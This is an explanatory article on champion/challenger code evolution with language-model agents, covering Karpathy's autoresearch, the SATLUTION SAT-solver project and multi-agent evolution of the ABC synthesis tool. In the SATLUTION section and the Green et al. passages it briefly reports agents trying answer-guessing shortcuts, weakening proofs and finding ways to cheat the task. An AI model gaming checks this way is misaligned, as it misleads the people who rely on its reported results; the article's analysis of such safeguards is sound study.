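# Champion/challenger code evolution with LLM agents

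## The loop and its parts

Champion/challenger code evolution is a way to improve software automatically. An agent built on a large language model edits a program, automatic checks confirm that the edited version still works, and a benchmark measures how well it performs. If the new version beats the best one so far, it replaces that version, and the next edit starts from it. The process can run for hundreds of rounds without anyone reading the code. The program may be a product, such as a web-template engine or a solver for logic problems, or the code that runs the agent itself.

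A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding code, the scaffold, gives it instructions, lets it open files and run commands, and returns the results to it. The code under improvement usually sits in a repository: a folder of files with a recorded history of every change, from which anyone can restore an earlier version. In outline the loop takes ten lines:

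```
champion, best = starting_code, benchmark(starting_code)
while budget_remains:
    idea = agent.propose(champion, log)
    challenger = agent.edit(copy(champion), idea)
    if not compiles(challenger): log.add(idea, "build failed"); continue
    if not passes_tests(challenger): log.add(idea, "test failed"); continue
    score = benchmark(challenger)
    log.add(idea, score, agent.analyse(score, best))
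    if score > best: champion, best = challenger, score    # promote
    else: discard(challenger)
```

The champion is the best accepted version of the code so far, and the challenger is the newly edited version that has to beat it. One pass through the loop is a cycle. Compilation and testing are gates, pass/fail checks that a challenger must clear before its performance counts. The compiler translates source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. The test suite runs the program on known inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers. This keeps a faster but incorrect challenger from reaching the benchmark, provided that some test covers the error.

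A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring performance on them, such as the number of seconds a program takes to finish. Promotion means replacing the champion with a challenger. The pseudocode promotes a challenger that wins by any margin, which is the keep-if-better rule. This rule is weak because scores vary even when the code does not. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a log of record runs for an open-source project that trains small language models, lists seven runs of the same command. Their scores on a composite test ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven missed a threshold of 0.2565. With that much variation, a loop can easily make a false promotion, which is accepting a challenger that scored higher but is not truly better.

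The selection set consists of the tasks whose results decide promotions. After many cycles, the champion may become fitted to the peculiarities of those tasks, so a careful experiment also has a held-out set, which never influences the loop and is used only to measure its results. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) evolved programs for logic problems on tasks from a 2024 competition, then measured them on tasks from the 2025 competition.

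### From proof to measurement

The idea of a program that improves its own code is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It makes a change only after formally proving that the change will yield higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. This guarantee is strong, but it requires someone to describe the hardware, the environment and the goal in axioms, and useful changes must have proofs short enough to find. Nobody can meet these requirements for a training script or a template engine, where the benefit of an edit depends on caches, data and typical inputs.

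Current loops replace the proof with a measurement by running the new version and checking its score. This takes little effort and works for almost any software, but the result is less general than a proof because the score covers only the tasks in the benchmark. The score is also affected by noise in the run.

Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the best-known early system of this kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its workflow. A person writes the task instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system draws earlier programs from a database, combines them with prompts, and sends them to language models, which write modifications. It compiles the modified code, scores and ranks it, and returns only the top-ranked correct programs to the database. This database is an archive of past versions from which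 new edits may start, so AlphaEvolve does not depend on a single champion. According to Yu and colleagues, AlphaEvolve works on one file and up to hundreds of lines of code, and uses thousands of model samples.

AlphaEvolve and similar systems are less agentic than the loop above. As *AgenticEvolve* (2026) points out, their default configurations produce each candidate with a single request to a model that has no tools for running code. An agent with a command line can compile its draft, read any error messages, fix the code and try a small experiment before the formal benchmark.

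### The smallest working example

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a loop short enough to read in an evening. An agent improves the code that trains a small language model. That code is a cut-down version of nanochat, another of Karpathy's projects. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) calls *autoresearch* a "minimal pattern" for autonomous experiments.

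The setup has three main files. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, about 630 lines that hold the model, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters) and the training loop. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and the evaluation, and Karpathy marks it "do not modify". The human edits `program.md`, which contains plain-English instructions for the agent.

In each cycle the agent edits `train.py`, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and reads one score. It keeps the edit if the score improved and discards it otherwise. That makes about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night. Each kept edit is committed to the repository, so the versions form a single lineage. The loop checks little besides the score. A challenger fails if the script crashes, for instance because the model no longer fits in the GPU's memory, but Karpathy's description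 includes no separate test suite.

The score is validation bits per byte, or `val_bpb`, and lower is better. It measures how well the trained model predicts text that it did not train on:

val_bpb = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here B is the length of the text in bytes, and p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A score of 1.0 means the model could, in principle, compress the text to one bit per byte, an eighth of its raw size. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens matters because the agent might change how the text splits into tokens, which would change the loss per token even if the model were no better or worse.

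The fixed five-minute training time makes different edits comparable, but it also favours edits that fit in more training steps. *AutoScientists* (2026), which set a team of agents to work on the same task, includes the full chain of kept edits. The unmodified script scored 0.99476. Halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each parameter update, roughly doubled the number of updates and brought the score down to 0.98573. A later edit removed one of the model's eight layers, which allowed 14 per cent more updates and improved the score by another 0.00188. The final score was 0.97769, so halving the batch size accounted for more than half of the total gain. Karpathy acknowledges that the loop finds the best model for one machine in that time budget, and that results from different machines are not comparable.

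Most edits fail. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Tan) reproduces a chart from the repository that shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. A larger run on eight GPUs, with the production version of nanochat, had reached 276 experiments and 29 kept improvements when Karpathy posted about it. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports about 700 experiments and 20 improvements over two days. The runs differed in hardware and starting code, so the ratios (18, 11 and 3 per cent) do not form a trend.

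Autoresearch uses the same validation text to choose which edits to keep and to compute its final score, so it has no held-out set. The best outside check comes from nanochat's own records. On 9 March 2026 Karpathy took edits that a private version of autoresearch had found on a 12-layer model and applied them to a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a composite of 22 evaluations fell by 11 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, so at least some of the benefit evidently carried over to the deeper model. The average score over five runs was 0.2690, well above the GPT-2 threshold of 0.2565, so a lucky run does not explain the record.

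### The tuning objection

Critics answered that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings that large laboratories have used for years. The kept edits give this criticism some support. Besides the halved batch, they include a longer cool-down at the end of training, several new learning rates and a changed frequency constant. These are hyperparameters, numbers that a person normally sets before training starts, and established algorithms already search for them. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) states the criticism that agents that only adjust numeric settings within a fixed architecture offer little beyond the classical tools, though its title takes the other side.

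Kahn quotes Karpathy's reply that older architecture search was far weaker than a language model that can write any code, learn from its earlier runs and look things up online. Logs from Karpathy's framework do contain edits that go beyond changing numbers. The accepted changes in *Beneath the Diff* (2026) include raising one optimiser constant from 0.95 to 0.97, which any tuner could have found, and replacing one type of normalisation layer with another. A tuner can make that replacement only if a programmer has already written both versions and made them selectable.

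In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this freedom improves results. They gave nine methods the same 24 hours of GPU training on the autoresearch task, with three repetitions each. The classical methods could vary 14 settings that a script had extracted from `train.py`. One of these methods, TPE, models where good and bad results have fallen so far and samples where good ones are more likely. The agents either chose values for the same 14 settings or rewrote the code freely. A hybrid named Centaur used a classical optimiser but let a language model override its proposal on 30 per cent of trials.

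| Method | What it could change | Best val_bpb (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting script | – | about 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | all of `train.py` | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | all of `train.py` | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

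An agent that could only choose hyperparameter values hardly improved on the starting script. Letting it edit the code freely helped considerably, and with the stronger model it matched TPE: their results differed by 0.0002, far less than the spread between repetitions. The objection mostly holds on this task, since a standard tuner did as well as a frontier model of early 2026 that could edit the whole file.

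It is less clear how far that applies to other software. The tuner depended on a script whose author had already defined the important choices as named constants, and Ferreira and colleagues set the permitted ranges by hand. Their agents returned a complete new `train.py` in one reply, without tools or any way to look things up, so the experiment did not test the internet access that Karpathy's answer partly relies on. Stronger models have also appeared since the experiment.

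### What the agent edits

Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve both work on a single function or file. The agent can read all of the code at once, a person can review each change quickly, and one number usually captures the goal.

A whole repository is harder because an edit in one place can break behaviour elsewhere. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, applied a variant of autoresearch to Liquid, the company's open-source template engine. The developer Simon Willison describes the set-up as a prompt file and a script that runs the test suite and then reports benchmark scores. About 120 experiments led to 93 commits, which made parsing and rendering 53 per cent faster and cut memory allocations by 61 per cent. The tuning objection is weak here because the gains came from dozens of small rewrites, and no list of settings existed for a tuner to search. SATLUTION, the system of Yu and colleagues,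 works on much larger codebases, namely solvers with tens of thousands of lines.

In the remaining case, the loop rewrites the agent's own scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known example. *SIA*, a paper on self-improving AI, lists the parts such a loop rewrites: the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the logic that calls tools, the policy for retrying after an error, and the code that extracts the final answer. The benchmark is a set of tasks for the agent, and the score is how many it solves. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* notes that elaborate scaffolds in general make it hard to separate the scaffold's contribution from the underlying agent's ability.

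In nearly all of this work, the language model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, stay fixed. An agent that edits "its own code" is therefore editing its scaffold or a codebase it maintains. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) calls the scaffold a "harness", and the newsletter Latent Space reported that many readers took the essay to place recursive self-improvement there rather than in direct changes to the weights. Autoresearch does train a model, but as Kahn stresses, that model is separate from the agent's and much smaller. The agent's own weights stay the same from one edit to the next.

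## A full cycle in a large codebase: evolving SAT solvers

SATLUTION (Yu et al., NVIDIA, September 2025) runs the champion/challenger loop on complete SAT solvers. They suit the loop because a machine can check every answer, and because a yearly competition supplies hard test problems and strong rivals. They are difficult to improve because experts have been tuning them by hand for decades.

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula over true/false variables and decides whether some assignment of values makes it true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, each joining variables or their negations with "or". For example, the clauses (a ∨ b), (a ∨ ¬b), (¬a ∨ b) and (¬a ∨ ¬b) each exclude one of the four possible assignments, so together they are unsatisfiable. Real formulas can have millions of variables, far too many to try every assignment. Most modern solvers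 use conflict-driven clause learning. They guess a value for one variable, work out which other values follow, and continue until they reach a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, the solver traces which guesses caused it, adds a clause that excludes that combination, and backs up. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists software verification, circuit checking and package installation among the problems that people translate into SAT.

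No known algorithm is fast on every formula. A solver's speed depends on rules of thumb for deciding which variable to guess next, when to restart the search, and which learned clauses to delete. An agent can change any of these rules, but it usually has to run the solver to find out whether a change helps.

### The starting point

Yu and colleagues began with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition: kissat-sc2024, kissat-mab-dc, kissat-mab-binary, BreakID-Kissat and AMSAT. Most of them descend from Kissat, an open-source solver by Armin Biere and others. Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024) list kissat-sc2024 and BreakID-Kissat first and second on the competition's satisfiable instances. The agents could combine ideas from all five codebases.

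The rules banned portfolios, in which several solvers work on the same formula and the first answer counts, so the five programs could not simply be bundled together. Each evolved solver had to be a single-threaded C or C++ program without external libraries. Otherwise, the easiest way to improve the score would have been to package existing solvers without developing any new solving method.

Two Claude models from Anthropic worked inside Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents. One planned each change and the other wrote the code. Before the evolution started, the researchers wrote the initial rules, the program that checks answers and the program that runs the benchmark, so the agents did not design the tests used to evaluate their work.

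### One cycle, step by step

A cycle starts with the planning agent. It reviews the accumulated code changes, the scores and the failures of earlier cycles, then draws up a plan for the next version. The coding agent carries out the plan across the repository, updates the build files and fixes compilation errors. Each version has its own folder with a fixed layout, in outline:

```
SATLUTION_27/
  src/            complete source code
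  build/          build scripts
  bin/            compiled solver and run script
  HYPOTHESIS.md   the planned change and the expected benefit
  CHANGELOG.md    the edits actually made
  RESULTS.md      benchmark results and conclusions
```

The three text files make each version traceable. The hypothesis comes before the benchmark, so a later cycle can compare the expected effect with the measured one. A script checks that the files exist and searches the source code for forbidden patterns, such as memory functions from outside Kissat's own allocator.

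The correctness gates come next. The system compiles the solver and runs it on 115 very simple formulas from the Kissat repository. These smoke tests are quick and catch crashes and obviously wrong answers. If one fails, the cycle stops and the coding agent receives a description of the error, such as a segmentation fault (an attempt to use memory that does not belong to the program) during preprocessing.

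A solver that passes then runs on a larger set of past competition problems with known answers. If it reports that a formula is satisfiable, it must also supply an assignment. The checker substitutes the values to see whether every clause holds, which is quick even for huge formulas.

A claim of unsatisfiability is harder to check because it covers every possible assignment, so the solver has to write a proof as it runs. SATLUTION uses the DRAT format, in which each line either adds a clause to the formula or deletes one. An external checker confirms that no added clause could turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. For most added clauses, it assumes the clause is false and follows the consequences until they contradict each other.

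The four-clause example has a two-line proof. The first line adds the clause (a). This is valid because if a were false, (a ∨ b) would force b to be true and (a ∨ ¬b) would force it to be false. The second line adds the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. This is valid because once a is true, the remaining two clauses force b to be both true and false. A proof that reaches the empty clause shows that the original formula has no solution.

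The check does not depend on the quality of the solver's code. In an experiment by Green and colleagues, one machine-written solver read long lines in 64-kilobyte pieces and lost any minus sign that fell on a boundary between pieces, which turned a negated variable into a plain one. The solver worked on the formulas it was built for. When the researchers ran it on other types of formula, the checker rejected one of its results, which exposed the bug. A valid certificate covers only one formula, so the solver may still fail on the next.

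Checking proofs also takes time, which the solver's score normally leaves out. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking takes roughly as long as solving. The competition allowed 45,000 seconds for checking, nine times the solver's limit, and treated an instance as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. Without such a limit, a loop could favour solvers that quickly produce proofs that are very slow to verify. One solver in Green and colleagues' experiments produced such proofs. Its score was 917 times better than the general-purpose solver's when checking time was left out, and 3.6 times worse when it was included.

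Early in the project, Yu and colleagues checked answers only at the end of the full benchmark. A faulty solver therefore wasted at least an hour and a half, and its score misled the agents about which changes worked. Moving the checks ahead of the benchmark solved both problems.

The benchmark consists of all 400 instances from the 2024 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. A cluster of 800 machines runs two solvers at once, with one instance per machine, so a complete round takes at most 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Running the 400 instances one after another could take 23 days.

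An analysis script then compares the results with those of earlier solvers, and the agent writes its conclusions in `RESULTS.md`. A successful challenger becomes the new champion. The paper does not specify a minimum margin or repeated runs for promotion.

### What the score rewards

The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, or penalised average runtime with a factor of two. For N instances and a time limit T:

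PAR-2 = (1/N) · Σ cᵢ, where cᵢ = tᵢ if the solver answers instance i correctly in time tᵢ ≤ T, and cᵢ = 2T otherwise

A lower score is better. With T at 5,000 seconds, each unsolved instance counts as 10,000 seconds. Suppose a challenger takes 4,000 seconds to solve an instance that the champion could not solve, and its times on the other 399 instances match the champion's. The total falls by 6,000 seconds, and the mean over 400 instances falls by 15 seconds. To get the same gain from speed alone, the challenger would have to solve, for example, 300 instances 20 seconds faster each.

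In the official 2025 results, unsolved instances accounted for most of the top two solvers' PAR-2 scores. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 instances and had a PAR-2 of 2,264.73. Its 73 failures contributed 1,825 seconds to that mean, about four fifths of the total. The runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 321 and scored 2,423.38. Its six additional failures account for 150 of the 159 seconds separating the two scores.

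Yu and colleagues define PAR-2 with the usual factor of two, but elsewhere they write that each timeout counts as 5,000 seconds. Under that rule, the 4,000-second solve would improve the mean by only 2.5 seconds instead of 15, so the score would reward work on the hardest instances much less. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

The choice of score affected what the agents worked on. In the early cycles, the main measure was the number of instances solved, and the agents concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas, which were often the bottleneck. When the researchers added PAR-2 and the numbers solved within time limits from 300 to 4,500 seconds, the agents shifted to satisfiable formulas of medium and high difficulty. Yu and colleagues calculated that satisfiable instances influence the overall PAR-2 slightly more, so a solver can improve its score even if it becomes a little worse at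 unsatisfiable ones.

The winner of the 2025 competition had that profile. By the official counts, it solved ten more satisfiable instances than the runner-up and four fewer unsatisfiable ones. This tradeoff helps the overall ranking but would be a bad one for someone who mainly verifies circuits, because an unsatisfiable formula often means that the circuit has no error of the kind being checked.

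The agents received PAR-2 scores only after cycle 33. Yu and colleagues feared that a clear competition score would lead the agents to "trick" it with odd optimisations, and wanted them to improve solving in general first. Whether the delay helped is uncertain, because no comparison run used PAR-2 from the beginning. The agents also started receiving the more detailed time measurements at the same time as PAR-2, so the move towards satisfiable formulas may have had more than one cause.

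Other feedback included memory use, the number of instances that no baseline solver could solve, and agreement with a "virtual best solver", a table of the best known result for each instance among the baseline solvers. A mismatch with the table's answers signals a wrong result and leads to a new rule.

### Rules that change with the code

The rules are Markdown files that Cursor adds to the agents' instructions. The researchers wrote the initial set and refined it by trying different prompts. It covers the basics of SAT, the folder layout, the gates and the scoring procedure. It forbids optimising for particular instances or predicting an answer without completing the search. It also requires a proof for every unsatisfiable result.

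The system adds to these rules as it runs. After a cycle, a script looks for compilation errors, wrong answers, missing documents and new types of failure, and an update program writes the lessons into the rule files. Some entries forbid patterns that caused problems, and others preserve strategies from the best solvers. For example, if a solver fails because it guessed that a formula was satisfiable, the program can add a "FORBIDDEN" block with the code that caused the failure and an explanation. The agents followed rules best when the researchers wrote them as shell commands or exact repository operations instead of general advice.

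Some of these checks are crude. One example script searches the source for the words `early_termination`, `predictive_sat` and `heuristic_result`, so it would miss the same faulty shortcut written under another name. The proof checker would still catch a false claim of unsatisfiability, so the text search mostly saves time. The same example files list a test "on Cycle 27 completion" as still to do, which suggests the automatic updates started well into the run, although the paper describes them as part of every iteration.

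Yu and colleagues also ran 20 cycles without the initial rules. Seven failed and eight produced significantly slower solvers, so at most five were useful. The agents tried shortcuts that guessed an answer, weakened the proofs by accident, or sped up only easy formulas. Agents that had only the rules they wrote themselves also did worse than agents that started with the researchers' rules.

This is good evidence that some initial guidance helps, but it does not measure the effect precisely. The 20 cycles were part of a preliminary exploration and had no matching 20-cycle run with the rules in place. The experiment also removed the whole rulebase at once, so it cannot show whether the SAT knowledge, the list of forbidden shortcuts or the required documents made the difference.

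### Seventy cycles

The main run lasted 70 cycles. PAR-2 on the 2024 benchmark fell fastest in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents could combine complementary strengths of the five starting solvers. At around cycle 50, the evolved solver began to outperform the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 instances. However, these instances were also the selection set, so SATLUTION had already used them for feedback dozens of times.

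Eleven variants had segmentation faults on some of the 400 competition instances, four failed the checks of answers or proofs, and nine were significantly slower. The system discarded all 24. The 115 smoke tests had evidently missed the segmentation faults. The paper does not give the total number of variants tested, and the cluster could test two per round, so the failure rate cannot be calculated as 24 out of 70.

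Yu and colleagues describe the trajectory as smooth and free of catastrophic regressions, citing the steady trend of the "accumulated mean performance". But an average over many cycles hides individual setbacks, such as the nine slower variants. The gates and the benchmark kept these variants out of the lineage, so later versions did not build on them.

Several of the surviving changes let the solver adjust its behaviour while it runs. For example, aggressive vivification, a procedure that tries to shorten clauses, helped prove formulas unsatisfiable but slowed the search for satisfying assignments. The agents added a multi-armed bandit, a learning rule that tries several settings and uses the more successful ones more often. The bandit kept most of the benefit on unsatisfiable formulas without slowing the solver as much on satisfiable ones. The agents later used similar controllers for restarts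 and for how the solver learns from contradictions.

Other changes reduced the memory the solver needs to track clauses, or added BreakID, an existing tool that removes symmetrical cases from a formula. SAT researchers already knew most of these ideas, and the agents combined, adapted and tuned them within a large program.

It is difficult to say which changes mattered, because the solver grew by more than 10,000 lines and the changes became too entangled for Yu and colleagues to remove one at a time and measure. They directly measured only the whole solver's performance, so their list of lessons is a plausible interpretation. Anyone who wanted to transfer a single technique to another solver would have to test it again.

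The language models cost $1,938.40. Evaluation took about 90,000 CPU hours, which Yu and colleagues value at $9,000 to $13,500 at Amazon's cloud prices. Testing the code therefore cost roughly five to seven times as much as writing it, so a shorter benchmark could have saved much more than a cheaper model. The estimate leaves out the researchers' time.

In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the AutoModSAT system used the original solver's median solving time as the limit during the search and restored the full 5,000 seconds only for the final evaluation. This saves computing time, but solving harder instances that take longer than the median earns no credit during the search.

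### The 2025 comparison

The most important test of the evolved solvers used the 400 instances from the 2025 competition, which the loop had not used. Yu and colleagues ran their three best solvers and the top two official entrants on their own cluster.

| Solver | Solved in the official competition | Solved on NVIDIA's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, three best solvers | did not compete | 347, 345 and 344 |
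| AE-Kissat-MAB (winner) | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat-public (runner-up) | 321 | 331 |

The three evolved solvers each solved 10 to 13 more instances than the competition winner. They also had lower PAR-2 scores on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. A lead of 13 instances is substantial in this field, since only three separated the official winner from the runner-up on the same cluster.

These results come from a rerun after the competition, although Yu and colleagues write of "new state-of-the-art results in the official 2025 competition". Both official entrants solved more instances on NVIDIA's machines, by seven and ten, so it would be wrong to compare SATLUTION's 347 with the winner's official 327. The competition also limited memory to 30 gigabytes, and several runs crashed on large formulas or proofs. For the rerun, Yu and colleagues mention the 5,000-second limit but no memory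 limit and no time limit for proof checking.

Yu and colleagues also don't say how they chose the three evolved solvers, which they call the "best" and "top-3", from the versions produced over 70 cycles. If they chose them by their 2024 scores, the 2025 set was a proper held-out test. If they ran many versions on the 2025 instances and reported the best three, the result is biased upwards, because some versions will do well partly by luck. All three beat the winner, but this offers limited reassurance because they come from the same run and probably share much of their code.

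The paper's claim to have beaten "human-designed" winners is also partly wrong, because the 2025 winner was developed with language models. *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes using DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to generate them and Claude 3.7 to write the code. The winning version mainly changed one function, `restart_mab()`, which controls how the solver chooses its strategy after a restart. The runner-up, from Biere's team, is the more suitable human baseline, and the best SATLUTION solver beat it by 16 instances.

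An agent may not need to edit a whole repository. Editing one function was enough to win the official competition. AutoModSAT also edits only seven functions in a simplified solver, because Sun and colleagues found Kissat and CaDiCaL (another leading solver) too complex for language models to modify effectively. AutoModSAT still improved PAR-2 by over 30 per cent on average compared with those two solvers on 11 specialised sets of problems.

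However, limiting an agent to small edits can put useful changes out of its reach. On one of the 11 sets, tuning Kissat's parameters with an ordinary tuner gave far better results than AutoModSAT. Most of the gain came from switching off two preprocessing steps, and neither switch was in the seven functions that AutoModSAT could edit. An agent with access to the whole repository could have changed them. SATLUTION shows that agents can work with such access, but nobody has compared the two approaches using the same model, starting solver and budget.

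### How autonomous it was

Yu and colleagues describe SATLUTION's process as "semi-automated" in their discussion, although they present the system as autonomous. Unsupervised agents "often struggled", and people had to fix wrong answers and memory errors. In later cycles, people also guided the agents' ideas, because the models could plan programming tasks well but knew too little about SAT to choose good research directions.

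The paper does not count these interventions or mark them on the performance curve, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the later gains. The solver overtook the 2025 winner on the selection set at around cycle 50, and human suggestions may be partly responsible. The results show what a small team of researchers with limited knowledge of solver internals could achieve in a few weeks with agents and a large cluster, but not that the loop would have reached the same level by itself.

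These are also the limits of 2025 models. In more recent experiments by Green and colleagues, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote complete solvers from scratch without human guidance during the run. Each agent worked on one family of related formulas for up to two hours and could submit up to ten versions for evaluation. A solver cost $37 on average. Across 189 families, the specialised solvers improved PAR-2 by an average factor of five over the most suitable of four recent competition winners, even with checking time included.

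Their design also handles selection more carefully. The agents received results for only 80 per cent of the formulas in a family, and the researchers measured performance on the other 20 per cent. The median ratio of held-out to training scores was 1.01, so there was little general overfitting. The process still involved the researchers, who refined the task after pilot runs exposed ways to cheat, then audited every transcript and solver and repeated seven invalid runs. The task was easier than SATLUTION's in one respect, since each solver had to handle only one kind of formula, while SATLUTION had to improve on all kinds at once.

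### The 2026 competition

An official entry would have settled many doubts about hardware, memory limits and selection, because the organisers run every solver under the same conditions on a new set of problems. There is no clear record of whether an evolved SATLUTION solver took part in 2026, but it seems unlikely. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, entrants must make their source code available, and in September 2026 Green and colleagues still described SATLUTION as closed-source and left it out of their comparisons. The competition's full proceedings had not appeared by then.

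By then, the organisers had created separate categories for solvers that AI systems had generated or tuned. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page, these solvers follow the same rules as the others and compete for their own award, but cannot win the regular prizes. A solver like AE-Kissat-MAB, which won the main prize in 2025, could therefore no longer win it.

*Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026) reports that satsuma-iter+kissat won the 2026 main track overall, solving 276 instances. The 2025 results are not comparable because the problems were different. Green and colleagues write that a general-purpose solver they assembled from more than a hundred of their specialised prototypes "won the SAT track". Since they also list satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner, they must mean a narrower ranking, perhaps the one for satisfiable instances. Even so, their agent-written solver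 has a result under competition conditions, which SATLUTION lacks.

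## One champion or several

SATLUTION accepted or rejected a whole solver at a time. This is simple, but rejecting a solver discards the good edits from that cycle along with the bad ones, and one program has to handle every kind of input. A loop can instead replace one subsystem at a time, or keep a separate champion for each kind of input. To do either, it must be able to score results separately for each subsystem or kind of input.

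### Three subsystems in one tool

ABC is an open-source tool for logic synthesis, the stage of chip design that turns Boolean logic into a compact network of gates and maps it to the components of a particular manufacturing process. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026), who also co-wrote the SATLUTION paper, applied the loop to a version of ABC with 1.2 million lines of C in more than 4,000 files. A small change in one part of such a program can affect distant parts because they share data structures.

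Three coding agents each worked in their own directory:

- The flow agent edited `src/opt/flowtune/`, which decides which optimisation passes to run and in what order.
- The logic minimisation agent edited `src/base/abci/`, which rewrites the network to make it smaller.
- The mapping agent edited `src/map/mapper/`, which chooses the physical components.

A single planning agent read the results and decided which subsystem to work on next. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the first cycle, the researchers wrote a tutorial on ABC's structure and the agents surveyed existing open-source extensions. After that, people stepped in only when more than ten attempts in a row had failed.

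Each new version had to compile and pass a formal correctness check. A cluster of 87 machines then ran every benchmark circuit through eight synthesis procedures and measured the timing and area of the results. Improvements went into the champion. If a change made the results worse, the system rolled back only the affected subsystem and kept the edits to the others.

The planner could also keep a change that brought only a partial gain. For example, a mapping change might shorten the longest path through a circuit but slightly increase its area. The keep-if-better rule would reject this change if the overall score fell, but the planner could keep it if it predicted that a later change elsewhere would make it worthwhile. Yu and Ren don't report how often the planner did this or how often its predictions were right, so the policy's benefit is unknown.

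Each cycle took two to three hours and used $60 to $80 of tokens. The whole project cost about $2,400 in tokens, including roughly $1,400 for the initial study of the code. The evolution cycles used 21 per cent of the tokens, enough to pay for six to eight cycles if cost is proportional to tokens. The paper includes a code sample from cycle 7 but doesn't give the total number of cycles or the cost of the machines.

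### Checking that two circuits are equivalent

A faulty edit to a synthesis tool can look like a large improvement, since a tool that loses half of a circuit produces a smaller one. Yu and Ren therefore checked combinational equivalence before any scoring. The checker looks for an input that makes the original and synthesized circuits produce different outputs. This is a SAT problem, and if it is unsatisfiable, the circuits agree on every input.

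Suppose the tool receives (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c), which needs three gates, and returns a ∧ (b ∨ c), which needs two. The two circuits give the same output for all values of a, b and c, so the new circuit passes. A faulty edit might instead produce a ∨ (b ∧ c), which also needs only two gates. When a is true and b and c are false, the original circuit outputs false and the faulty one outputs true. The solver finds this counterexample, the cycle ends, and the planner receives the feedback.

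Circuits with memory are harder to compare because their outputs depend on earlier inputs. The evolved code did not move or change the registers that hold this memory, so the checker only had to compare the logic that feeds each register. According to Yu and Ren, more than 90 per cent of tokens went to functionally valid versions because the check stopped faulty ones early.

The proofs cover only the benchmark circuits, so the evolved tool could still mishandle another circuit. The checker is also part of ABC, and the paper doesn't specify whether the loop ran it from an unmodified copy. An unmodified copy would be safer, because an edit to shared code could damage both the synthesis and the check.

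### How the gains combine

Yu and Ren ran an ablation, a comparison in which some parts of a system revert to their original form. They set the average score of the starting tool, which already included published extensions such as FlowTune, to 1.00, with lower scores being better. Plain ABC scored 1.21, so those extensions improved the score more than the evolution that followed.

When only one subsystem was evolved, the score was 0.962 for flow tuning, 0.957 for logic minimisation and 0.988 for mapping. If evolving each subsystem reduced the score by a fixed proportion, regardless of changes to the others, the combined score would be the product of these three.

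| Evolved subsystems | Product of separate scores | Measured score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow tuning and minimisation | 0.921 | 0.924 | +0.003 |
| Flow tuning and mapping | 0.950 | 0.939 | −0.011 |
| Minimisation and mapping | 0.946 | 0.942 | −0.004 |
| All three | 0.910 | 0.917 | +0.007 |

The evolved mapper did better than expected with either of the other two evolved subsystems, but all three together did worse than expected. Adding the mapper reduced the score, where lower is better, by 1.2 per cent in the starting tool, 2.4 per cent with evolved flow tuning, and 1.6 per cent with evolved minimisation. With both in place, it reduced the score by only 0.8 per cent.

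The pairs don't predict the full result either. If the subsystems interacted only in pairs, the joint score would be:

(0.924 × 0.939 × 0.942) / (0.962 × 0.957 × 0.988) = 0.899

The measured score of 0.917 is about 2 per cent higher. This may be because the subsystems partly remove the same waste, so the last one added has less left to improve.

This makes it risky to judge changes one at a time. A loop that promoted only changes that gained at least 2 per cent would reject the evolved mapper in the starting tool, accept the same code after the flow tuner had evolved, and reject it again if both other subsystems had evolved. A test against the current champion measures only what a change adds to that champion, so a loop may need to retry rejected changes later and check whether accepted ones are still useful.

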